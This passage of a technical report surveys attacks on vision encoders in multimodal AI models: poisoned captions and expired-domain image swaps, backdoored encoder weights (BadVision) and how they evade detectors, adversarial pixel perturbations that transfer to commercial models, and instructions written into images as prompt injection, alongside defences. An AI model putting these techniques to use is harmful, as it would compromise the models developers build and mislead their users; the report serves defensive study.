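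The remedy depends on where the fault is. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) recommends a better encoder when the information is missing, and better training to connect visual features with words when it is present but unused. Outsiders can't place probes inside closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't trace the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* this way. *See, Think, Use* (2026) offers a partial substitute that needs only a model's answers. The model reports what it sees in pairs of images that differ in a relevant detail, and the test checks whether its final answers follow from those reports. This can show that a model ignored something it had reported correctly, but if the report is wrong, the fault could be in any of the three parts.

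## Can a poisoned vision encoder compromise every model built on it?

An attacker can put a hidden fault into a vision encoder by posting misleading images and captts where a developer will collect them, or by altering a finished encoder's weights and publishing it. Encoders with altered weights have compromised complete multimodal models that keep the encoder frozen. The research on poisoned captions is mainly about image classification, so it is weak evidence of how a multimodal model would behave.

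### Poisoned captions

CLIP's training moves each image's vector towards that of its caption, even if the caption is false. Suppose someone posts the same photograph of a red truck on several pages, each time with a caption about bananas. Training moves the photograph's vector towards the vectors of those captions, and little counteracts this because that exact photograph never appears with an accurate caption.

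Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to test such attacks on CLIP-style training. They used CC3M, a public collection of 3 million captioned web images, and ResNet-50, a convolutional image encoder. For each test, they picked a photograph and a wrong category from ImageNet's 1,000. Three poisoned pairs made the model choose that category in 40 per cent of attempts. With 15 poisoned pairs in a collection of 15 million images, the attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The attack can fail because CLIP trains both an image encoder and a text encoder, and training may reduce the loss by changing the text encoder without corrupting the image encoder.

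They also planted backdoors by adding a small patch, covering less than 1 per cent of the picture, to 300 images and giving those images captions about one category. Adding the patch to test photographs then made the model choose that category about half the time.

With 300 poisoned images, the patch had about the same effect on the encoder's vectors whether the collection held 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, the effect weakened once the collection passed a million. The number of poisoned images therefore seems to matter more than their share, at least in collections of up to 3 million images. Larger encoders were easier to backdoor, but the largest one tested had only about 30 million weights, a tenth as many as LLaVA's encoder.

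### Images that change after the list is published

An attacker also needs a way to get the images into a collection. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten collections released as lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can change what it serves. For each collection, about $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images, the share that Carlini and Terzis had used for their backdoor. Even new lists were exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on its release day, domains holding 0.1 per cent of its images were on sale for less than $1,000 in total.

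Someone who buys a domain can replace its images but not their captions, which are fixed in the list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether replacing images alone was enough, using a private copy of LAION-400M, which has about 400 million pairs. They replaced images whose captions already named the category they wanted. With 1,000 images replaced, or one in 400,000, a newly trained CLIP-style model put a chosen photograph in the wrong category 60 per cent of the time. This test is the closest in scale to the original CLIP.

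The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC3M, only one domain had changed owners and begun serving different pictures, and its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. But when the researchers bought some of the expired domains and served nothing from them, they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

### What publishers have changed

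The publishers of six collections, including CC3M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, responded by releasing a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes even slightly. Carlini and colleagues added an option to img2dataset, the most widely used download program, that discards any image whose hash doesn't match the published one.

Not all datasets include hashes. MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which were released after the first version of the paper, had none when the researchers revised the paper. Two older face datasets included hashes, but nearly all the download programs ignored them. COYO-700M has perceptual hashes, which tolerate harmless changes such as resizing, but an attacker can design an image to match one.

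When LAION (2024), the non-profit that publishes the LAION collections, released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs, it said it had computed hashes in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. The hashes later helped it remove 2,236 links to suspected child abuse material without opening the images. LAION names two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA1, while Carlini and colleagues say the collections use SHA-256. People can construct two files with the same MD5 hash, but it is far harder to make a file that matches the hash of someone else's existing photograph. The older functions should therefore still protect against attackers who buy expired domains.

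A matching hash shows only that the image hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. A photograph that had a false caption from the start will still pass. LAION-5B draws on web crawls up to September 2022, so an image replaced before early 2023 could also have a matching hash.

Strict checking discards a lot of data. CC3M originally had 3.3 million images. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Many of the others may simply have been resized or saved in another format. A developer who turned the check on would lose 62 per cent of the available images, which is a strong reason to leave it off.

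### Finding poisoned pairs

Filtering can catch image-caption pairs that were false from the start. The simplest filter uses a model to remove pairs whose caption doesn't seem to fit the image, but a model trained on poisoned data may have learned that they do fit. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for unusual image vectors instead. They trained a CLIP-style model on the suspect data, then compared the vectors of randomly chosen batches of images.

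Images with the same trigger end up close together and far from everything else. But if one image in 10,000 has the trigger, a batch of 1,024 will rarely contain two of them, so a poisoned image usually has no close neighbours. One of the scores that Huang and colleagues tested measures this isolation:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

Here $q$ is the image being tested, $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the batch, and $d_k$ is the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose $k$ is 16, the truck photograph's 16th nearest neighbour is 0.6 away, and each of its 16 neighbours has its own 16th nearest neighbour 0.2 away. The photograph then scores 3. An image in a region where images are evenly spaced scores about 1.

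The table shows how well the score worked on CC3M. Detection is the chance that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, like the encoder in LLaVA.

| Attack | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-50: detection | ViT-B/16: attack success | ViT-B/16: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph with false captions | 100.0% | 99.96% | 100.0% | 98.51% |
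| Patch with false captions | 100.0% | 99.86% | 99.8% | 96.42% |
| Faint picture blended into the image | 75.9% | 99.88% | 95.8% | 88.43% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 74.7% | 98.74% | 36.2% | 86.16% |
| Patch with true captions | 95.0% | 97.10% | 19.0% | 71.48% |

Detection was weaker with the vision transformer, particularly when the captions were true and the attacker had only added a patch to pictures of the target category. That attack also rarely succeeded against the transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest screening the data with a ResNet-50 even if the final encoder will be a transformer. The patch backdoor in the transformer used ten times as many poisoned images as the one in the ResNet-50, so the transformer may be harder both to attack and to screen.

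The researchers then used a closely related score to remove the 10 per cent of images that looked most isolated, and retrained the ResNet-50. Attack success fell below 1 per cent for most triggers and to slightly above 1 per cent for two, with little effect on normal accuracy. Removing 1 per cent of the images was enough to stop the patch trigger. Since only 0.01 per cent of the images were poisoned, at least 99 of every 100 removed were harmless, but many of these were worthless anyway, such as notices reading "this image is no longer available". Scanning took 15 minutes on four graphics cards, not counting about 100 card-hours to train the model that produced the vectors.

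These results come from weak models, with about 17 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Detection remained consistent on a collection of 12 million images, but recent encoders are trained on billions of image-text pairs.

The scan also found what looks like a backdoor that nobody planted. CC3M contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues computed a small pattern that made their own model classify 92.38 per cent of ImageNet test photographs as the cake. A similar pattern they found for a published model from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, worked on 98.92 per cent. This kind of search can also produce patterns that fool a model for other reasons, so the high success rates alone don't prove the cake pictures were responsible. Repetition in ordinary web data could still have much the same effect as poisoning.

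### Training that resists poisoning

A developer can also keep the suspect pairs and change the training. *CleanCLIP* (2023) adjusts the image and text encoders separately to weaken false links between them. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) uses a language model to list what should be visible in an image with each caption, such as wheels for a truck. Training then reduces attention to image patches that match nothing on the list, and patches containing a trigger should be among them. It also gives less weight to pairs whose images match the list poorly.

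The tests of both methods used COCO, with 100 poisoned images for each attack. The figures measure how often a caption the attacker wanted came first in the ranking.

| Attack | No defence | *CleanCLIP* | *Semantic Shield* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 90.66% | 5.35% | 0.9% |
| Faint colour changes | 100.0% | 36.12% | 0.0% |
| False captions: dogs as boats | 77.12% | 57.69% | 2.23% |
| False captions: trains as zebras | 55.32% | 69.49% | 0.0% |

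*CleanCLIP* did poorly on false captions, but it was designed to defend against backdoors, not poisoning without a trigger. COCO is also tiny compared with the datasets usually used to train encoders. Ishmam and Thomas warn that their method may work less well on charts and abstract text, which many multimodal models need to read, because it is harder to list the visual features expected in these images.

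### An altered encoder offered for download

Most developers download a vision encoder instead of training their own. An attacker who alters a published encoder doesn't have to get anything past a data filter. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested this with a method they call BadVision. They altered LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder and MiniGPT-4's EVA ViT-G/14 encoder. Both models keep their encoders frozen.

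For an ordinary photograph, the altered encoder should produce nearly the same features as the original. For any photograph containing the trigger, a faint pattern that people don't notice, it should produce the features of a different picture chosen by the attacker. Liu and Zhang trained this behaviour with 5,000 unrelated photographs and needed no access to the language model.

The attack passes to models built on the encoder because it works even when their other components function normally. If the chosen picture is the Mona Lisa, the projector receives features much like those of a real photograph of the painting, and the language model describes them correctly. In one example, LLaVA described a parked bus as a painting of a woman with a beautiful smile. Its answers to follow-up questions would also be about the painting. Earlier attacks on multimodal models often made them insert a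 fixed sentence, which a user would notice more easily.

Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful when the model's caption mentioned the main content of the attacker's picture. Across images from five datasets, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 98 to 99 per cent of the time on MiniGPT-4. The same altered encoder also worked every time in the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 without further training. An attacker who poisons instruction data instead, as a later section covers, usually has to repeat the attack for each model.

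A faint pattern computed to work on any photograph with the unaltered encoder succeeded in only 10 to 53 per cent of cases with LLaVA and at most 3 per cent with MiniGPT-4. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from altering the encoder's weights.

The next table shows the effect on eight benchmarks. The first three test captioning and the next two test question answering. The three versions of POPE test whether a model can tell which objects are present.

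| Test | LLaVA-1.5: original encoder | LLaVA-1.5: altered, no trigger | LLaVA-1.5: altered, trigger | MiniGPT-4: original encoder | MiniGPT-4: altered, no trigger | MiniGPT-4: altered, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| Flickr30k | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 4.4 |
| VizWiz | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 6.0 |
| GQA | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 | 31.7 | 37.2 | 27.0 |
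| VQAv2 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
| POPE, adversarial | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 59.6 |
| POPE, popular | 85.5 | 85.4 | 1.2 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 59.6 |
| POPE, random | 86.9 | 86.8 | 1.2 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 61.6 |

Liu and Zhang report an average relative error of 77.6 per cent for LLaVA with the trigger. A plain average of the relative losses in the table is about 86 per cent, so they may have weighted the tests differently. The same calculation gives about 45 per cent for MiniGPT-4, whose answers to questions changed little, partly because they were poor to begin with. LLaVA kept about 35 per cent accuracy on GQA and VQAv2, mostly because more than a third of the questions have two possible answers. It got 54 per cent of those right, which is close to guessing, but only 14.73 per cent of the open questions.

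Without the trigger, the altered encoder lowered LLaVA's captioning scores by about four to five points and left its other scores almost unchanged. A developer might notice the drop if they had results from the original encoder to compare against, but would otherwise have no reason to be suspicious.

An attacker still needs to get the trigger into an image that the model processes. Liu and Zhang note that changes to an image as it spreads online may destroy the faint pattern, a problem they leave unsolved.

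### Why classification results don't carry over

Liu and Zhang also tried to get the same result by poisoning captions. They applied Carlini and Terzis's method and a newer one, BadCLIP, to two CLIP encoders, then measured the cosine similarity between the features of triggered images and those of the attacker's picture. The largest increase was from 0.232 to 0.265. BadVision, on the larger encoder used in LLaVA-1.5, raised the similarity from about 0.29 to 0.85.

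CLIP's loss uses only one vector per image, which has 512 numbers in these encoders. An attacker can make a model classify a truck as a banana just by moving that vector towards the vector for "banana". A multimodal model instead receives detailed features that can contain more than 40,000 numbers, and a caption gives the attacker little control over them. Carlini and Terzis had already seen a milder version of this problem, where some of their backdoors worked when the model compared images with category names but failed when researchers trained a new classifier on the encoder's output.

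A high success rate in classification therefore doesn't show that poisoned captions would compromise LLaVA. LLaVA might still be vulnerable, though, because the measurement only covered similarity to one particular picture. A poisoned encoder might shift the features enough to make a model mention a banana without matching any specific photograph of one. A more direct test would be to attach poisoned encoders to a language model and ask it questions.

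### Does the backdoor survive further training?

Many newer models, including Qwen3-VL, start from a published encoder but keep training it. Clean training images don't contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalise the hidden behaviour. The behaviour can still disappear as a side effect when the weights change.

Liu and Zhang trained their altered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean images for three more epochs. Attack success fell only from 100 to about 94 per cent. The similarity between triggered images and the attacker's picture fell from 0.85 to 0.79, so the training had begun to weaken the backdoor.

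Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, studied models that control robots from camera images and instructions. During fine-tuning for new tasks, the weights of the vision encoder, projector and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the parts that handle movement. The researchers planted a backdoor, triggered by an object such as a blue mug, in the parts that changed little. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time on one set of simulated tasks and 79.8 per cent on real robots. An earlier backdoor that didn't target the stable parts succeeded 31.7 and 36.6 per cent of the time, respectively.

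Both experiments involved far less training than Qwen3-VL, whose developers updated all the weights on roughly 2 trillion tokens. There is no known test of whether an encoder backdoor survives training on that scale. The robot results suggest that survival depends on how far the affected weights move, so a backdoor is probably less durable in a model like Qwen3-VL than in LLaVA. The results don't show how much training would remove it.

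### Checking a downloaded encoder

A digital signature offers the clearest protection to a developer who wants a particular published encoder. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check that the file came from the holder of that key and hasn't changed. This would expose an altered copy of CLIP on another site, however well the attacker had hidden the backdoor. A signature can't reveal a backdoor that the publisher added or that the encoder learned from poisoned data. It also doesn't help with a modified encoder from an unknown developer, since there is no trusted original to compare it with. Liu and Zhang only advise developers to use certified sources where possible.

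Inspecting the weights could help in those cases, but the available tests have large gaps. DECREE, a detector for image encoders, searches for a small pattern that makes many different images produce nearly the same features. It divides the size of that pattern by the largest possible change and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. DECREE caught BadEncoder, an older attack, in both CLIP and EVA. It missed BadVision, which trains the encoder to pass this kind of test. The CLIP encoder altered by BadVision scored 0.220, almost the same as the original's 0.223.

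Researchers have had more success detecting backdoors in text encoders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, tested a detector on 3,600 clean and backdoored models and reported an F1 score of 89.9 per cent. F1 combines the share of backdoors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Their method looks for inserted text that makes the vectors of all the words in a sentence unusually similar. LLaVA discards CLIP's text encoder, so the result doesn't show whether backdoors can be detected in the vision encoder, which LLaVA does use.

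A developer can avoid downloading a tampered encoder by training one from scratch, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3, but then has to guard against poisoned web data directly.

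## Can small changes to an image mislead the model?

An adversarial perturbation, unlike a backdoor trigger, works on a model that nobody has tampered with, so checking a file's signature or the source of the training data does not protect against it.

### What a limit of 8/255 allows

Each colour value in a typical image file is a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a limit of 8/255, an attacker can change each value by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the range. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all 338,688 values in a 336 by 336 image.

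Tiny changes add up if they all push the model in the same direction. Suppose that moving any one value by 8 steps changes the score for the answer "a bus" by 0.0001. If the attacker moves every value in the direction that raises the score, the total change is about 34. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.06. Real effects don't add up this neatly, but this is why ordinary camera noise rarely makes the model mistake a truck for a bus, while a computed pattern of the same strength can.

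Words, which an attacker can only replace whole, don't allow such fine control.

In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) attacked three models whose weights they had. The table shows the models' accuracy on two sets of questions before and after perturbations of at most 4/255.

| Model | TextVQA, original | TextVQA, perturbed | VQAv2, original | VQAv2, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.6% | 10.9% | 76.4% | 30.3% |
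| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.1% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 14.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 76.5% | 18.3% | 75.8% | 34.1% |

The newer models answer ordinary questions about text in images far better than LLaVA does, but the attack damages them at least as much. In LLaVA, the vectors for the original and perturbed images start out similar and become less similar through the layers of the encoder. The difference persists in the language model.

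### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on perturbed images. In symbols, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,p,\,y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the image, $p$ the question, $y$ the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ the next-token loss. The inner maximization finds the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the current model's loss the most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly despite that perturbation. Each change in the weights creates new weaknesses, so the search starts again for every batch.

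Finding the worst perturbation exactly would take too long, so developers approximate it in a few steps. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the model, so a training update with three steps takes roughly four times as much computation as usual. A model trained this way can still fail against an attacker who spends longer searching for a perturbation.

### Robust encoders as replacement parts

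It is cheaper to train only the vision encoder this way and then put it into an existing model. TeCoA, a method first designed for image classification, trains CLIP's encoder to keep matching a perturbed image to the text for its correct category. FARE doesn't need labels. *Robust CLIP*, the paper that introduced it, describes training that preserves CLIP's original vectors:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\big\|_2^2\right].$$

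The new encoder $\phi$ should give a perturbed photograph of a truck the same vector that the original CLIP gives the clean photograph. LLaVA's projector and language model can then use the new encoder without retraining, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) presents as the method's main practical advantage. Sim-CLIP also trains on pairs of clean and perturbed images and keeps its vectors close to CLIP's.

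*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) adapts preference optimisation for the same purpose. It updates only the encoder's weights, using the model's own description of the clean image as the preferred answer and its description of the perturbed image as the rejected one.

An encoder that has to reproduce CLIP's vectors has little freedom to rely on more robust features. CLIP's training never required those vectors to be stable, so some of the information in them probably depends on fine patterns that a small perturbation can alter.

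### Building the model around a robust encoder

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) dropped this requirement. It used encoders that other researchers had already trained on perturbed images, and trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them.

Training a full model for every candidate would be expensive, so they first used a quick test. They fitted a single table of weights $W$ that maps the robust encoder's vector $\phi_r(x)$ as closely as possible onto CLIP's vector $\phi_c(x)$:

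$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(W)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\,W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big),$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch. The mapped vectors can be compared with CLIP's text vectors, so the encoder can classify images by category name. The researchers then attacked these classifications with perturbations of at most 1/255. Two large encoders from the AdvXL family held up well. Their developers had trained them on perturbed web images with captions and then on ImageNet. Encoders trained on perturbed ImageNet photographs alone did poorly.

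The results for complete models include captioning scores, measured with CIDEr. CIDEr compares a model's caption $c$ with $m$ captions that people wrote for the same image, $s_1$ to $s_m$:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(s_j)}{\|g_n(c)\|\,\|g_n(s_j)\|}.$$

The vector $g_n$ records how often each $n$-word phrase appears in a caption, giving more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset. Matching "red truck" therefore raises the score more than matching "in the". The final score is the average of the results for phrases of one to four words, multiplied by a constant. Good models score above 100 on COCO, since the score isn't a percentage.

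The next table gives averages over two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question-answering datasets (accuracy). The attacker had access to the model's weights, could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and repeated the search with several reference answers.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
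| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, perturbed ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L had only the first kind of training, on web images with captions. Under attack, it beat FARE by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points, and it also did better on clean images. The attack still halved its accuracy on questions.

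Retraining LLaVA doesn't explain the gain. In a separate experiment, Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaVA with each encoder, and under the same strong attack FARE scored 18.0 on COCO while AdvXL-G scored 47.1. But we can't tell how much of this difference comes from keeping FARE close to CLIP and how much comes from data, because FARE learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs and the AdvXL encoders learned from a web-scale collection. Training an encoder with FARE's objective on that larger collection would show how much staying close to CLIP matters.

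The researchers also conclude that captions matter more than scale, but this is a guess because none of their encoders had large-scale adversarial training without captions. The quick test is also supported by little evidence, since only three of the encoders it covered went on to full training. It did rank the ImageNet-only encoder below the other two, but that encoder was also much smaller.

### Why a fragile encoder can't be rescued later

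Malik and colleagues next applied adversarial training during LLaVA's instruction tuning. With AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised scores under the strongest attack by 1.9 CIDEr points for captioning and 4.3 percentage points for question answering. With the original CLIP, it lowered captioning scores on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and question answering from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent, while scores under the strongest attack stayed at or near zero.

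In these runs CLIP was frozen, and only the projector and language model could adapt. If a perturbation moves a truck's vectors to where a bus's would normally be, the language model can't learn to answer "truck" for those vectors without also getting real buses wrong. The result therefore shows that later parts can't make up for a fragile encoder. CLIP itself can still be made somewhat robust, as FARE does.

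Updating an already robust encoder made the model easier to mislead. When AdvXLCLIP-L was trained along with the rest of the model, the captioning score under the strongest attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, probably because brief training on a small dataset erased some of what the encoder had learned from a much larger one. Adding CLIP as a second encoder reduced robustness even more. On COCO, with a limit of 4/255 and a simpler attack, a model using AdvXL-G alone scored 93.2, while one using both AdvXL-G and CLIP scored 18.1, because the attacker only has to mislead the weaker encoder.

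### The cost on ordinary images

Compared with CLIP, AdvXLCLIP-L lowered LLaVA's captioning score on clean images by 4.2 CIDEr points and its average accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Adversarial instruction tuning roughly doubled both drops. Accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, fell more than average, from 42.9 per cent with CLIP to 39.0 per cent with AdvXLCLIP-L and 36.3 per cent after adversarial instruction tuning. FARE reached 31.0 per cent, so the newer encoder still clearly improves on the earlier replacement encoders.

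The robust encoder has a larger disadvantage in bad weather. The researchers compared captions for lightly and severely degraded COCO images. As simulated fog thickened, LLaVA's score fell by 14 per cent with CLIP and by 61 per cent with AdvXLCLIP-L. With severe loss of contrast, the scores fell by 31 and 95 per cent, respectively. The score fell less with AdvXLCLIP-L than with CLIP on heavily compressed files, but on only one of the four kinds of blur. The researchers emphasise AdvXLCLIP-L's advantage over FARE in these tests, but its larger loss in fog matters to a developer choosing between it and ordinary CLIP for a dashboard camera. Training against small changes to each pixel doesn't prepare an encoder for a large, smooth change across the whole picture.

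### Toxic output

Perturbations can also make a model more likely to write offensive text. Malik and colleagues paired perturbed images with about 1,200 prompts chosen to draw out toxic replies and used a classifier to label the answers.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Toxic answers, limit 16/255 | Limit 64/255 | Limit 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
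| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At 16/255, the most robust model gave about a third as many toxic answers as the model with CLIP, although none of its training was about toxicity. The table has no count for unperturbed images, so the prompts alone may have caused some of its 196 toxic answers.

The attack also wasn't as strong as it could have been. Any perturbation allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255, so a perfect search would do at least as well with the higher limit, but CLIP's count fell from 573 to 503. A better attack might produce more toxic answers from every model in the table, including the robust ones.

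### Random changes before the model sees the image

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image just before an ordinary LLaVA processed it. This raised scores under attack from almost zero to about the level of the robust models, and lowered scores on clean images only slightly.

The perturbation seems to depend on a delicate arrangement of pixel values. Adding noise raised the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for a perturbed image and its clean original from 0.53 to 0.71. In the robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so noise could raise it only slightly.

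Chen and colleagues shifted perturbed images sideways, moving the pixels that fell off one edge to the other. A shift of 3 pixels restored many of LLaVA's correct answers, but a shift of 14 helped much less. LLaVA's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a 14-pixel shift moves almost every patch's contents to a different place on the grid without changing them. The perturbation therefore depends on how pixels line up within patches.

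Their defence smooths each image slightly, then shifts, rotates or rescales it by a random amount. Against attacks of size 4/255, it raised LLaVA's score on COCO from 15.0 to 101.9, compared with 115.1 for clean images without the defence. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on TextVQA from 4.4 to 56.2 per cent. On clean images, the defence lowered captioning scores only slightly, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 4.2 points on TextVQA, where smoothing can blur small print.

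In these tests, the attacker prepared the image without knowing that the defence existed. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the common assumption in tests of such defences. The assumption may be realistic for an attacker who has only downloaded the public model, but it is a poor basis for long-term security because attackers can learn how a service processes images.

An attacker who knows about the random changes can look for a perturbation that works on average across many of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used this method against earlier defences. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), averaging over 10 random versions was enough to remove the benefit of the transformations entirely. That experiment used a network that labels each pixel of an image, so the result may not hold for multimodal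 models.

Two recent tests used attackers that took the defence into account. Malik and colleagues gave their attacker the range of the noise and averaged over several noisy copies. The noise still helped substantially, but they warn that this result doesn't extend to an attacker who adapts fully to the defence. Chen and colleagues attacked their own defence on TextVQA, using exact gradients where available. This overcame part of the protection, but accuracy remained higher than with no defence. Averaging over more random versions generally lowered accuracy further, so it isn't clear how far it would fall.

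Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that a defence based on noise can pass the usual checks even when it works by making gradients hard to compute. A stronger attack can break such a defence. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, report that existing defences of this kind for CLIP degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. Other defences use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to clean the input. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) covers four diffusion-based defences for text and multimodal models, and finds that nobody had tested any of them against an attacker who takes the cleaning step into account.

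Random transformations are an easy way to hinder an attacker who hasn't studied the system, but the evidence doesn't support relying on them against one who has.

### Do perturbations work on closed models?

An attacker who can't inspect a closed model can prepare an image on public encoders and hope that it also works on the closed model, as in the attack on Bard described earlier. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five commercial models in August 2026. The researchers perturbed 1,000 photographs, each to resemble a different chosen picture, with a limit of 16/255. Each model described both the perturbed photograph and the chosen picture, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success.

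| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

The average success rate was 66.7 per cent. The scoring doesn't seem too lenient, because an older attack scored the same way succeeded only 0.1 per cent of the time on six slightly earlier commercial models. But success here means that the model described the wrong main subject, such as a bus instead of a truck, not that the attacker could dictate a sentence or get past a refusal. The limit on pixel changes was also twice the 8/255 used in most of the tests above.

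*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports similar rates of 69.2 per cent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7, using a different method. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* are newer than any of these and may respond differently.

Filtering the image weakened the attack but did not stop it. On the six earlier models, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time with no filter, 80.3 per cent after ordinary JPEG compression and 58.7 per cent after the most effective of six filters. These perturbations probably survive filtering better than those in *SmoothShift* because the attacker designed them to work on many encoders, so they depend less on the exact pixels any one encoder receives.

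Perturbations transfer less well when the attacker prepares them on a single model. Malik and colleagues found that images computed against LLaVA with CLIP hardly affected versions with FARE or AdvXL, even though all used the same language model. Transfer depended on whether the encoders were alike. Companies that build on the same few public encoders may therefore share weaknesses, and an unusual encoder offers some protection, at least until attackers also prepare their images on similar encoders.

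### Instructions written in the image

None of these defences stops indirect prompt injection, in which an image carries a readable instruction. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a photograph of a noticeboard, and one of the notices tells AI systems to do something else. The attack succeeds if the encoder records those words accurately and the language model treats them as a request from the user. This differs from the "iPod" label that made CLIP misidentify an apple, because here the model may identify everything in the picture correctly.

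A robust encoder would still pass on an instruction written in the image. It is trained to ignore changes of a few steps in each colour value, but black writing on white paper uses nearly the whole range. Developers can't train the encoder to ignore writing, because people want models to read signs, forms and screenshots. Smoothing or noise strong enough to hide the instruction would also hide the rest of the text. As encoders get better at reading, they may pass on small or faint instructions that older ones missed.

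The defence therefore has to come after the encoder. Developers can train the language model to treat words in an image as content to describe rather than instructions to follow, and can require the user's approval before an assistant sends a message or spends money. Neither measure depends on how the image was encoded, and both also apply to web pages and documents, where the same problem exists without images.

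## Can poisoned fine-tuning data plant hidden behaviour?

An attacker who adds examples to the instruction-tuning data can teach a model wrong answers. In experiments, 50 to 1,000 poisoned examples were often enough. Some attacks change what the model says about one subject for anyone who asks about it. Others plant a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger appears.

### Changing what a model says about one subject

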